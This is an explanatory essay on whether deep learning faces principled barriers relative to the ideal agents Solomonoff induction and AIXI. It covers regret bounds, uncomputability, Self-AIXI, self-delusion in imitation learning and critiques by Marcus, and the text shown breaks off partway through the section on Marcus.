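# Deep learning measured against ideal agents: is there a barrier to advanced AI, and would it show in advance?

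## Solomonoff induction, AIXI and how deep learning works

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical account of the best predictions a learner could make from experience, and AIXI does the same for actions. Ray Solomonoff published his theory in 1964, and Marcus Hutter later combined it with decision theory to obtain AIXI. Both assume unlimited computation, so nobody can run them, but researchers use them as a standard for judging practical learners.

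Most AI systems in use today are neural networks, which are large formulas with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A procedure called gradient descent adjusts the weights in many small steps until the formula predicts its data well. Every such system falls short of the ideal, as every computer program must, but people disagree about how much this matters. Would any part of this shortfall keep AI from matching skilled people across most cognitive work, however much computation and data its builders added? If so, would experiments on existing systems reveal it in advance, or would people learn of it only when the advanced systems failed to arrive?

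The evidence so far is mixed. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, mentions AI runs that translated a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks, and others that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. It also says that today's models have clear practical limitations in continual learning (lasting learning from new experience after training), very long tasks and robust planning.

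### Prediction as an average over programs

Data alone never determine what comes next. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with a function that maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range. It sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it sends 0 to 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible values at 0, about 15 quintillion for each. A learner that gave all these functions equal weight would know nothing about the value at 0, even after seeing every other value.

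So a learner needs a prior, which is a set of weights it gives to hypotheses before seeing any data. It cannot get its first prior from past problems, because learning from them which priors work well is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it.

Once the prior is chosen, probability theory determines how the learner updates and predicts. After each observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights to sum to one. To predict, it averages the hypotheses' predictions using their current weights.

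For example, suppose there are three hypotheses about a sequence of 1s and 0s: "always 1", with weight 1/4; "alternate 1, 0", with weight 1/8; and "fair coin", with weight 1/2. (The remaining 1/8 belongs to hypotheses left out of this example, and the rescaling removes it.) The observed sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0.

| Seen so far | Always 1 | Alternate 1, 0 | Fair coin | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
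|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The first 0 eliminates "always 1". No sequence can eliminate the coin hypothesis, but it gives each symbol probability 1/2, so its unscaled weight halves with each symbol. After four symbols, that weight is 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32. The alternating hypothesis gave every symbol probability 1, so it keeps its original weight of 1/8, or 4/32. Its share of the total is therefore 4/5, and the predicted probability that the next symbol continues the alternation is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

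Solomonoff induction is this calculation with the three hypotheses replaced by every hypothesis that a computer program can express. What remains is to choose the weights, and here the theory uses program length. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a random number of a thousand digits with a number made of a thousand 9s. Both take a thousand digits to write out, but a one-line loop prints the 9s, whereas a program for the random number has to contain nearly all of its digits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program $p$ that prints it:

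$$K(x) = \min_p\{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $U$ is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program (a different choice of $U$ shifts all complexities by at most a constant). Probabilistic sources such as the coin also have a complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes their probabilities. Solomonoff's prior gives a source $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$. Each additional bit of complexity halves the weight, so simple sources start with much more weight than complex ones, but every computable source starts with some. The toy weights above would follow from complexities of one bit for the coin, two for "always 1" and three for the alternating source.

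The same predictor has a second description that needs no talk of sources. Feed $U$ with random bits from coin flips, treat whatever comes in as a program, and ask how likely the output is to begin with $x$. Any particular program of length $\ell$ turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so the answer is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

where $x*$ stands for any output that starts with $x$, and the sum counts each program once, without useless bits at its end. To predict the next symbol, one divides the $M$ of the longer string by the $M$ of the string seen so far. Up to a constant factor, this gives the same probabilities as the weighted average over all computable sources. The coin flips favour no program over another of the same length, so the preference for simplicity comes out of the construction: short programs are easier to hit by chance.

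### What the error bound guarantees

The case for calling this an ideal rests on a simple theorem. A weighted average of probabilities is never smaller than any one of its weighted terms, so if a hypothesis has prior weight $w$, the average gives every sequence at least $w$ times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to what happened. Measured this way, the average loses at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits more than the hypothesis, on any sequence of any length. This excess is called regret. In the toy case the alternating source has a rescaled weight of 1/7, so regret against it stays below $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8 bits, however long the sequence; after 1, 0, 1, 0 it is about 2.5. With Solomonoff's weights, the limit is $K(\nu)$ bits against every computable source $\nu$ at once.

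Solomonoff's own version concerns the predicted probabilities. If $\mu$ is the true source of the data, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{x_t}\big(M(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; K(\mu)\ln 2 + O(1)$$

The bracket is the difference between the probability the ideal gives each possible next symbol and the probability someone who knew the source would give it. The left side adds up the squares of these differences over an endless future. The right side is a finite number, a constant times the complexity of the source. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is about 693 plus a constant, so over a million symbols the average squared error is under a thousandth. The learner need not know anything about the source except that some program computes its probabilities. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016),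 gives a simpler bound for data without randomness: the total number of wrong guesses is at most about 1.4 times the length in bits of any program that generates the sequence.

The theorem limits the total error but not when the errors occur. A source can behave simply for a million symbols and then change, and no learner can predict the change. Describing the change adds to $K(\mu)$ and so raises the limit. Leike's thesis also points out that the ideal predictor's remaining doubt fades more slowly than any computable function. After $n$ ones, it still gives a 0 a probability of roughly $2^{-K(n)}$, which is higher when the number $n$ is simpler. A 0 is therefore slightly more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that this looks strange, but answer that the probability is negligible in both cases.

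The version of the bound most relevant to deep learning covers a learner that has already seen a lot of data. After $n$ symbols, the bound on expected future error depends on $K(\mu \mid x_{1:n})$, the length of the shortest description of the source given the data so far. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a sequence that repeats one picture with a complexity of about a million bits. The original bound allows about a million errors, but once the picture has appeared, the remaining description is roughly "print that again", and almost no further errors are expected. Experience therefore reduces future errors to the extent that it shortens the description of what comes next. A learner that has read a large library should need few examples of a new task if the library contains most of what the task requires, and many otherwise.

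### AIXI and a score for intelligence

Prediction alone does not tell an agent what to do. AIXI adds actions and rewards. In each cycle the agent takes an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$ together with a reward $r$, a number. The environment is an unknown program $q$ that turns actions into observations and rewards. If the current cycle is $k$ and the last one is $m$, AIXI's choice is the following, in the form that Hutter explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012):

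$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program $q$ that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, would output exactly the specified observations and rewards. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length. This is Solomonoff's prior with actions as an extra input. AIXI learns by dropping programs that contradict the past. The square bracket contains the total reward from now until the end. The alternating "max" and "sum" signs represent the plan. Each sum covers what the environment might send back, weighted by probability, and each "max" takes the best action where the agent has a choice. The "arg max" selects the first action of the best plan. The agent takes that action, observes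 the result and repeats the whole calculation.

In Hutter's order, the sum over programs stands inside all the maximisations, so the agent has to plan without knowing which program is the true one. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) prints the sum further out, in front of the later maximisations. Read literally, that version picks the best later actions separately for each environment, as though the agent would learn the truth after one step, so the agent would have no reason to gather information. In Hutter's version, an action that yields information is worth taking whenever the information will lead to more reward later, so AIXI explores without being told to.

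A game from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) shows why an agent needs to look ahead. The agent starts at the bottom of a playground slide. In cycle $k$ it can rest, for a reward of $2^{-k-4}$, or climb, for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down in the next cycle whatever it does, and receives $2^{-(k+1)}$. An agent that considers only the next reward will always rest. But climbing and then sliding gives more than five times the total reward of resting twice, so any agent that plans two cycles ahead will climb.

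Legg and Hutter wanted a single number for how well an agent does across all such games. They define universal intelligence, now usually called the Legg-Hutter measure, as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ again gives simple environments more weight. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, scores very low. It collects a high reward in chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and so adds little to the sum. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has paid off after which observation scores higher, because it picks up simple regularities almost everywhere.

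AIXI has, by construction, the highest possible average score across environments, but a specialised agent can do better in a particular one. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter note in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that AIXI does not in general explore enough to approach the best possible reward in every environment, even in the long run.

### Why no computer can run the ideal

If a 500-bit program prints a certain string, the string's Kolmogorov complexity is at most 500 bits. Proving that it is exactly 500 requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those will still be running without having printed anything. Alan Turing proved that no general method can distinguish a slow program from one that will never finish. We can therefore find upper bounds on Kolmogorov complexity, and may be able to improve them, but no general method can confirm that a bound is the true value.

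The universal probability $M(x)$ has the same difficulty. We can run all programs side by side and add $2^{-\text{length}(p)}$ whenever a program $p$ prints $x$. The running total rises towards $M(x)$, but there is no general way to tell how far below it the total still is. AIXI is even harder to compute. Hutter's earlier papers describe its actions as limit-computable, meaning that some program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but without any sign that it has settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that AIXI as normally defined is not limit-computable. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is limit-computable, because it doesn't need to decide exact ties. The Legg-Hutter measure can't be computed for the same reasons, since it requires the complexity of infinitely many environments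 and the total future reward in each.

The ideal can still serve as a standard. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) compares it with perfect chess. A complete search of the game tree would give perfect play. No computer will ever carry out that search, but chess programs are useful approximations to it.

### Deep learning in the same terms

A language model is a network that reads a sequence of text fragments and gives a probability to each possible next fragment. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a design that passes the sequence through a fixed number of layers of calculation. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $p_\theta$ for the resulting probabilities. In the first and longest phase, pretraining, the developers look for weights with a low average log loss over an enormous collection of text:

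$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

The regret bound above is stated in terms of this loss. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is the average number of bits per fragment that a compression program would need if it used the network's predictions, so a lower loss means the text can be compressed further. Gradient descent reduces the loss by calculating, for a small batch of text, which direction each weight should move, moving all the weights slightly that way, and repeating with the next batch.

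The procedure includes no explicit hypotheses, priors or Bayes' rule, but they can still emerge from it. A network might be trained on millions of short sequences, of which two in seven come from "always 1", one in seven from "alternate 1, 0" and four in seven from a fair coin. Of the training sequences that begin 1, 0, 1, 0, four fifths come from the alternating source and always continue with a 1. The rest come from the coin and do so half the time, so nine in ten continue with a 1 overall. The network minimises its log loss on that beginning by assigning a probability of 0.9 to a 1. If training went perfectly, the finished network would give the Bayesian prediction at every point in the table. Its prediction would change from 0.71 to 0.90 only because its input had grown longer, since its weights would stay fixed. This is a simple instance of in-context learning, which is improvement within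 one input sequence without any change to the weights.

Genewein and colleagues base their comparison between pretraining and the ideal on this fact. They describe pretraining a very large predictor on internet text as a way to approximate universal compression with limited resources, and say the approximation improves with scale. In principle, the same method extends to sequences from arbitrary programs. They attach two conditions, "sufficient model expressivity and powerful enough optimizers", both of which the imagined network above met by assumption.

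Pretraining produces a predictor, and several additions turn it into something closer to an agent. In reinforcement learning, developers let the model attempt tasks, score the results and adjust the weights to make well-scored behaviour more probable. They also let it write a chain of thought, intermediate text that it can draw on as it continues, so that it can use more computation on harder questions. Finally, they connect it to software that lets it run code, search the web and store notes. After training, the weights mostly stay fixed. A user's correction lasts only while it remains in the model's input or notes, and can change the weights only if the developer trains the model again.

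AIXI has no such phases. It learns in every cycle and plans explicitly with everything it has learned. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether a model trained by reinforcement learning plans in a similar sense or merely has good habits. They also warn against comparing a finished model with an AIXI that has no data. AIXI is a learning algorithm that begins with no data, so its counterpart is the untrained network together with its whole training procedure. A finished model should be compared with an AIXI that has read the same training text. By the bound for experienced learners, that is a much higher standard than an AIXI without that data.

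### Shortfalls and barriers

A shortfall is any gap between what a real learner achieves and what the ideal would achieve on the same data. Shortfalls arise for different reasons, and one example can show most of them. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a string made up of every 74th binary digit of π, a pattern that the ideal would eventually recognise. The string looks like coin flips to a person and passes every ordinary statistical test for randomness. If a 1,000-bit program generates it, the ideal makes at most about 1,400 wrong guesses in total, while a learner that misses the pattern keeps guessing wrong half the time.

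A network might fail here because of limits on what it can represent. It has finitely many weights and applies a fixed number of layers to each symbol, which may not be enough to produce the next digit far along the string, whatever values the weights take. Aslanides and colleagues remarked more generally in 2017 that a network's finite capacity restricts the environments that deep reinforcement learning can plausibly solve. More layers, a chain of thought or a calculator can help because each adds steps to the computation.

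Even if suitable weights exist, training still has to find them. Gradient descent works by small improvements, but half of a method for computing π presumably predicts the digits no better than guessing, so there may be no series of small improvements that leads to the whole method. It is not obvious that a larger network would solve this problem, but a better sequence of training problems, worked examples or a different search procedure might.

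Training might also succeed, but only after a billion digits where the ideal needed a few thousand. This shortfall in the use of experience does little harm where data are plentiful, as text has been, but it hurts in a new job, laboratory or market, where the learner has to manage with what it has seen so far.

These causes interact, so removing one limit may only move the difficulty elsewhere. For example, a chain of thought extends what a network can compute, but training must then discover useful chains, and discovering them by trial and error uses up experience.

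None of this yet amounts to a barrier of principle, which must meet two further conditions: more computation, more data and ordinary extensions of the method cannot remove it, and it blocks advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed skilled people across most cognitive work. Uncomputability meets the first condition, because no machine can ever run Solomonoff induction. It gives no reason to expect the second, since people do not run Solomonoff induction either, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov without searching the whole game of chess. A proof that networks cannot equal the ideal therefore does not show a barrier to advanced AI. Showing one would take a proof, or strong evidence, that networks lack something that skilled people have and most cognitive work requires.

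Frozen weights, by contrast, plainly hamper present systems in any job where a person would improve over months. Whether they form a barrier depends on how far notes, longer inputs and periodic retraining can replace lasting learning, and on what counts as an ordinary extension. Someone who counts any change to the training procedure as ordinary will find fewer barriers than someone who allows only larger versions of today's models, even if they agree about every experiment.

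It is hard to measure how far a network falls short of the ideal on ordinary text, because nobody knows what loss the ideal would achieve. For sequences from the three toy sources, anyone can work out that the right answer is 0.9 and see how close a network comes. On text, finding a better predictor shows that the old one fell short by at least the difference between their losses. Failing to find one doesn't show that the remaining gap is small, because computation can approach the ideal's loss only from above, and there may be a much better program that nobody has found yet.

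## The view that no barrier of principle is known

Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Shane Legg, make the strongest case for optimism. In a report first published in June 2026 and since revised, they argue that theory gives some reason to think developers could push the current approach as far as superintelligence "without fundamental theoretical blockers". They define superintelligence as AI that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. If the argument holds for superintelligence, it would also hold for AI that only matches skilled people.

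In the same passage they call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive at the moment", and add that fundamental shortcomings of today's approach may become apparent in the near future. Although nobody has found a principle that stops the approach, its success has not been shown either. They also define the approach broadly, to include current research on continual learning and on agents that build general models of the world. A critic could therefore accept much of what they say and still expect larger versions of today's models to stall.

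They argue that training on log loss leads to Bayesian prediction, and that Bayesian prediction over all programs is Solomonoff induction. On this view, a good enough predictor can do much of AIXI's planning, and search and reinforcement learning can do the rest. Each step needs assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about those assumptions.

### From log loss to Bayesian prediction

The network that learned to answer 0.9 was one case of a general result with a short proof. Suppose a developer makes each training sequence by picking a source $\nu_i$ with probability $w_i$ and letting it generate a string $x$. Across the whole training set, $x$ then turns up with probability

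$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x)$$

The expected log loss of a predictor $p$ then splits into two parts:

$$\sum_x \xi(x)\log\frac{1}{p(x)}=\sum_x \xi(x)\log\frac{1}{\xi(x)}+\sum_x \xi(x)\log\frac{\xi(x)}{p(x)}$$

The first part comes from the randomness of the data, and no predictor can reduce it. The second part, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it is zero only when $p=\xi$. (This follows from $\ln z\le z-1$, with $z=p(x)/\xi(x)$.) So the predictor with the lowest expected loss is $\xi$ itself. Its probability for the next symbol is

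$$\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\frac{\xi(x_{1:t})}{\xi(x_{<t})}=\sum_i\left[\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(x_{<t})}{\xi(x_{<t})}\right]\nu_i(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

The term in brackets is the source's weight after Bayesian updating, so the best predictor is the weighted average from the toy table, with each source's share of the training data as its prior.

A real network reaches this optimum only if some setting of its weights computes these averages and gradient descent finds that setting. Even a network with nearly perfect loss can be badly wrong on unusual inputs, because the loss is an average over the training distribution. If a certain opening occurs in one sequence in a million, and the network's loss on the prediction that follows it is 10 bits above the optimum, the average rises by only a hundred-thousandth of a bit.

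The proof also concerns expected loss, as if the developer had an endless supply of fresh sequences. Real training sets are finite, and Ebtekar and colleagues point out that fitting a finite sample does not determine how a network behaves on unseen inputs, even if the sample came from Solomonoff's distribution. They conclude that good results on new inputs must come partly from a bias the network has before training, perhaps towards simple functions.

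### From many sources to all programs

Now suppose the developer generates training data by feeding coin flips to a universal computer as programs and recording the outputs. By the second description of Solomonoff's predictor, the output begins with a string $x$ with probability $M(x)$. The derivation above still holds with $M$ in place of $\xi$, so the predictor with the lowest expected loss is Solomonoff induction. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, so in practice the developer has to stop each one after a fixed time. The network then approaches a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction, which gets closer to the full version as the time limit increases. Researchers have already trained networks on such data.

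Language models learn from text instead, so it matters how much of the space of programs the text covers. If a source produced one training sequence in a million, the regret bound guarantees that the ideal mixture loses at most about 20 bits more than a specialist in that source. The learner can therefore recognise even a rare source quickly when it appears again. The bound gives no such guarantee for a source that is absent from the data. For this coverage, Genewein and colleagues rely on the enormous range of tasks that internet text contains or implies.

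They also see a possible advantage in training on such data. The constant that depends on the choice of universal computer can be large enough to matter in practice. One remedy they suggest is to collect as much data as possible from sources people care about and train an approximately universal predictor on it, so that the data partly substitute for a well-chosen universal computer.

### What a better predictor would have to know

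A sceptic might suspect that some other method could predict better than Solomonoff induction, in which case approaching it would be a poor goal. Ebtekar and colleagues answer this in their Theorem 3. They give the ideal access to a store of information $q$, which might hold the whole World Wide Web, and write $M^q$ for the resulting predictor. A rival $\mu_p$ runs on code $p$, which may include data of its own. On any string $x$ whatever,

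$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\le\;\log\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}+c$$

Here $L$ is total log loss, $M^{p,q}$ is the ideal with access to both $p$ and $q$, and $c$ depends only on the universal computer. The fraction measures how much reading the rival's code would help the ideal. If reading it would help by 50 bits, the rival can beat the ideal by at most about 50 bits.

The proof has two steps. An ideal predictor that can read $p$ can also run it, so it does about as well as the rival. Giving it $q$ as well cannot make it much worse. The rival's lead over $M^q$ is therefore no larger than that of $M^{p,q}$, up to a constant.

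Suppose $x$ lists the results of 1,000 future matches, each a fair toss-up given everything in $q$. The ideal loses about 1,000 bits. A rival whose code happens to contain the results loses almost nothing, and the theorem allows exactly that lead. A rival with a billion bits of code about other matters gains at most the constant. The older bound, $K(\nu)$, allows this second rival a lead of up to a billion bits because it counts all of a rival's code, even code irrelevant to the data. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no small program can create information about the data for itself, even with random numbers.

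If a person or a specialised method predicts better than the ideal, the theorem implies that they have information the ideal lacked, and that giving the ideal this information removes their lead. This rules out one kind of barrier, because it means that universal induction leaves out no other ingredient of good prediction, at least when computation is unlimited.

The theorem doesn't show that trained networks come anywhere near this standard. It limits how far other predictors can beat $M^q$, but a network may fall short of $M^q$ by any amount. No network can have the same guarantee. For any computable predictor, one can build a contrarian that gives high probability to whichever symbol the first predictor rates less likely. On a string made up of the symbols the contrarian rates more likely, the first predictor loses at least one bit per symbol and the contrarian loses very little, so the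 gap keeps growing with the length of the string. The contrarian needs hardly more code or running time than the first predictor. Adding it to the mixture doesn't solve the problem, because one can build a new contrarian for the enlarged mixture.

No amount of training removes this shortfall, so it meets one condition for a barrier of principle. It is doubtful that it meets the other, because ordinary cognitive work seldom consists of strings built to defeat a particular predictor. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, in which a general system might approximate the bound against rivals that use far less computation than it does. They see preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate universal induction.

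### Replacing planning with self-prediction

AIXI predicts with Solomonoff's method and then searches through every possible plan. If an agent needed that search, a good predictor would be only a small part of it. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, showed how an agent might do without most of the search. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps two weighted averages: $\xi$, over programs for the environment, and $\zeta$, over policies that might describe its own behaviour. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history $h$.) It chooses

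$$a=\arg\max_{a}\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as it predicts it will. AIXI's formula has a "max" at every future step, whereas this one has a single "max", at the present step. The chosen action is at least as good as the agent's predicted behaviour. The agent then learns from its own choice, so its next self-prediction is a little better, and the improvements build up over time. *AlphaZero* and *MuZero*, game-playing programs from DeepMind, do something similar when they train a network to predict the moves that their search recommends.

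A small game shows how this can go wrong. In each round the agent can take 0.3 points or enter a room with two levers. One lever gives 1 point and the other gives nothing, and the agent knows which is which. AIXI would enter at once. But suppose Self-AIXI's initial self-model assigns only a 0.2 probability to pulling the 1-point lever once inside. Entering then looks worth 0.2 points, so Self-AIXI takes the 0.3. Because it never enters, it never learns that it would pull the 1-point lever.

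Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's, but they excluded such traps by assumption. They assumed that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which means roughly that its remaining shortfall is not much worse after actions it avoids than after those it takes. They conjectured that this holds except in exotic cases. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) call the proof's assumptions unjustified, crediting an earlier criticism by Cole Wyeth. They repair the proof by making the agent occasionally act at random. In the lever game, the agent would sometimes enter the room by chance, pull the right lever, and soon start to enter on purpose. However, because it never stops experimenting, it can only get close to the best performance.

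Kim and Lee also drop the model of the environment. Their agent, AIQI, directly predicts how much reward will follow each available action, using a weighted average over possible predictors of reward. Once it has seen the total reward that followed a past action, it adds that total to its record. It usually takes the action with the highest forecast. They prove that it eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible performance. In one setting of their theorem, where each step's reward is worth 1% less than the previous step's and the margin is a tenth of the maximum, AIQI acts at random about once in 10,000 steps and totals its rewards over 917 steps.

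These results show that an agent can replace explicit planning with prediction and still approach the best performance, but they give no limit on how long that takes. They also require the agent's averages to include a correct description of the agent itself, although its behaviour depends on those averages. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, stress that Self-AIXI's convergence depends on this requirement. The known solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that predicts programs that may consult it, and that randomises where a definite answer would contradict itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies this solution to Self-AIXI, and suggests that the agent resembles human planners, who make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

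Experiments also provide some support. Catt and colleagues compared practical approximations of the two agents, and the approximation of Self-AIXI did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

The assumption that matters most for present AI is that the agent is a perfect Bayesian learner. Kim and Lee say that, because of this assumption, theory of this kind sets aside the problems of continual learning, such as forgetting old skills while acquiring new ones. A network can imitate a Bayesian learner within one input, but the proofs require an agent that keeps learning from everything it has experienced.

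### Search and reinforcement learning

Pretraining on text doesn't produce Self-AIXI, because it trains the network to predict what writers wrote, not to find the action that would earn the most reward. To turn this predictor into a general agent, Genewein and colleagues would add explicit planning, including search while the model works on a task. Reinforcement learning would let the model practice in simulations or in the real world, and this practice may also supply data once good text runs out.

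More computation allows more search, but Genewein and colleagues caution that brute-force search fails almost everywhere outside toy problems, and that advances in chess and elsewhere came from searching more selectively. Known algorithms that approximate AIXI directly are guaranteed to improve with more computation, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. So the last step depends on networks supplying good guesses about where to search, and on tasks where developers can score the results. Using networks to guide search has worked well in board games, but how far both conditions extend is an empirical question. Genewein and colleagues also concede that theory of this kind has not been the main driver of progress in AI.

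### When an imitator takes its own choice for evidence

Using a predictor as an agent creates a problem unrelated to how well it predicts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analysed this problem with a game in which an expert knows which of two boxes holds a prize. Hutter and Legg co-authored this paper too.

A prize is behind one of two doors, A and B. An expert knows where it is and tries the correct door on 99 attempts in 100. That door sticks on one attempt in ten, and the wrong door never opens. A network trains on records of the expert's attempts and their results that leave out what the expert knew. When the network observes the expert trying door A, it should assign a 99% probability to the prize being there, because the expert's choice is good evidence.

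Now let the network choose. It has no idea where the prize is, so its prediction of the expert's first move is even, and it picks A at random. If it treats this move as it treated the expert's, it again becomes 99% sure of A. It predicts that the door will open with probability 0.89, when the true figure is 0.45. If the door then stays shut, the error persists:

| Event | Belief in A if its own choice counts as evidence | Correct belief in A |
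|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It tries A | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| A stays shut | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| It tries A again | 0.999 | 0.09 |
| A stays shut again | 0.99 | 0.01 |

After the first failure it tries A again nine times in ten, when it should switch to B about nine times in ten. After the second failure it is more confident in A than it was after the first. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Their example is a fast-food assistant that wrongly tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu, accepts the correction, and then repeats the mistake, as though its earlier answer were evidence about the menu.

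The fault appears even in a perfect predictor. On the expert's records, achieving the lowest log loss requires predicting exactly the middle column, so training on more such records only makes the network more consistently wrong. Prompting the network to continue a record that ends in success doesn't help either, because choosing the goal is also an action, and the network will treat that choice as evidence that the prize is behind whichever door it picks.

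Researchers at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, describe a related fault called predictor-policy incoherence, in which the model's implicit prediction of who is acting distorts its choices, as in the lever problem. Suppose a model has learned from chess games by masters and beginners, and someone uses it to find the move most likely to lead to a win. Its forecast for each move allows for the possibility that a beginner will play the rest of the game, so it may avoid a sharp opening that it could have played well.

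Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions. The two ways of updating differ in one factor. With $\theta$ for the location of the prize, $a$ for the action and $o$ for the result,

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)\qquad P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The second formula drops $P(a\mid\theta)$, the evidence from the choice itself, and keeps the evidence from its result. This gives the right-hand column of the table. An agent that follows this formula tries each door with probability proportional to its current belief in that door, learns from what happens, and under broad conditions eventually acts as the expert would.

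AIXI never has the problem, because its programs take actions as inputs and don't predict them. Self-AIXI avoids it by keeping its model of itself separate from its model of the environment, but Meulemans and colleagues note that this separation also keeps it from modeling itself as part of the environment. A language model has one set of weights and one stream of text, so it has to learn the separation.

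Dropping the factor requires knowing what causes what. If a host placed the prize behind whichever door the player chose, the choice would determine where the prize is, and the first formula would be correct. It isn't always possible to tell from records of attempts and results which game produced them. In some domains, what the expert knew can be inferred from the observations because they are so rich, and then the two formulas nearly agree. A developer can help by recording what the expert saw, where possible.

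Training can also teach a learner not to treat its own choices as evidence. Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual error signals, in which the learner tries a door itself and the trainer scores that choice against the door the expert would have tried. The learner can then discover that its own choices carry no hidden knowledge. This method needs an expert who can say what to do in every situation the learner gets into. Reinforcement learning needs no expert, because the learner sees that doors it picks blindly hide the prize only half the time. However, it has to practise by acting itself. Kim and Lee prove that if AIQI learns from someone else's history, it can settle on the actions that worked best for that person and stay well short of the best available to it.

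For language models, these remedies work only where the model can practice. In programming, for example, developers can let the model act and score the result, so it can learn how much evidence its own choices provide. A doctor's notes, however, may record a treatment but omit some of what the doctor noticed in the room, and collecting more notes of the same kind won't supply the missing information.

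## The view that deep learning has limits that scale will not remove

Many researchers think that current AI lacks something that larger models trained in the same way would also lack, but they disagree about what it is. Gary Marcus wants neural networks combined with explicit rules and symbols, Yann LeCun wants them to learn from video and other sensory data, and Richard Sutton wants them to learn from the results of their own actions. Of the three, only Marcus objects to relying on neural networks alone.

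### What Marcus, LeCun and Sutton think is missing

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, holds that neural networks generalise well to examples like those they trained on and badly to examples outside that range. In the 1990s he trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. Given the odd number 1111, such a network tends to answer 1110. A person sees the rule "repeat the input", but a network of that type learns the weights for each output digit separately, and the weights for the last digit were never trained to produce a 1. His 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* extended the criticism to the larger networks of the time.

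In June 2025 he found new support in *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Apple researchers tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The models solved small stacks and failed completely on larger ones, even when the prompt included the procedure for solving them. Critics replied that a stack of $n$ discs takes $2^n-1$ moves, so solutions to the largest puzzles were longer than the models could write.

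Marcus's remedy is to add variables, rules and a stored model of the world that the system can consult and update. When developers connected language models to software that runs code, he counted this as a vindication. So by his own account, a model that writes and runs a program already has part of what he recommends. He still thinks much is missing. The Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that in September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just released, was artificial general intelligence.

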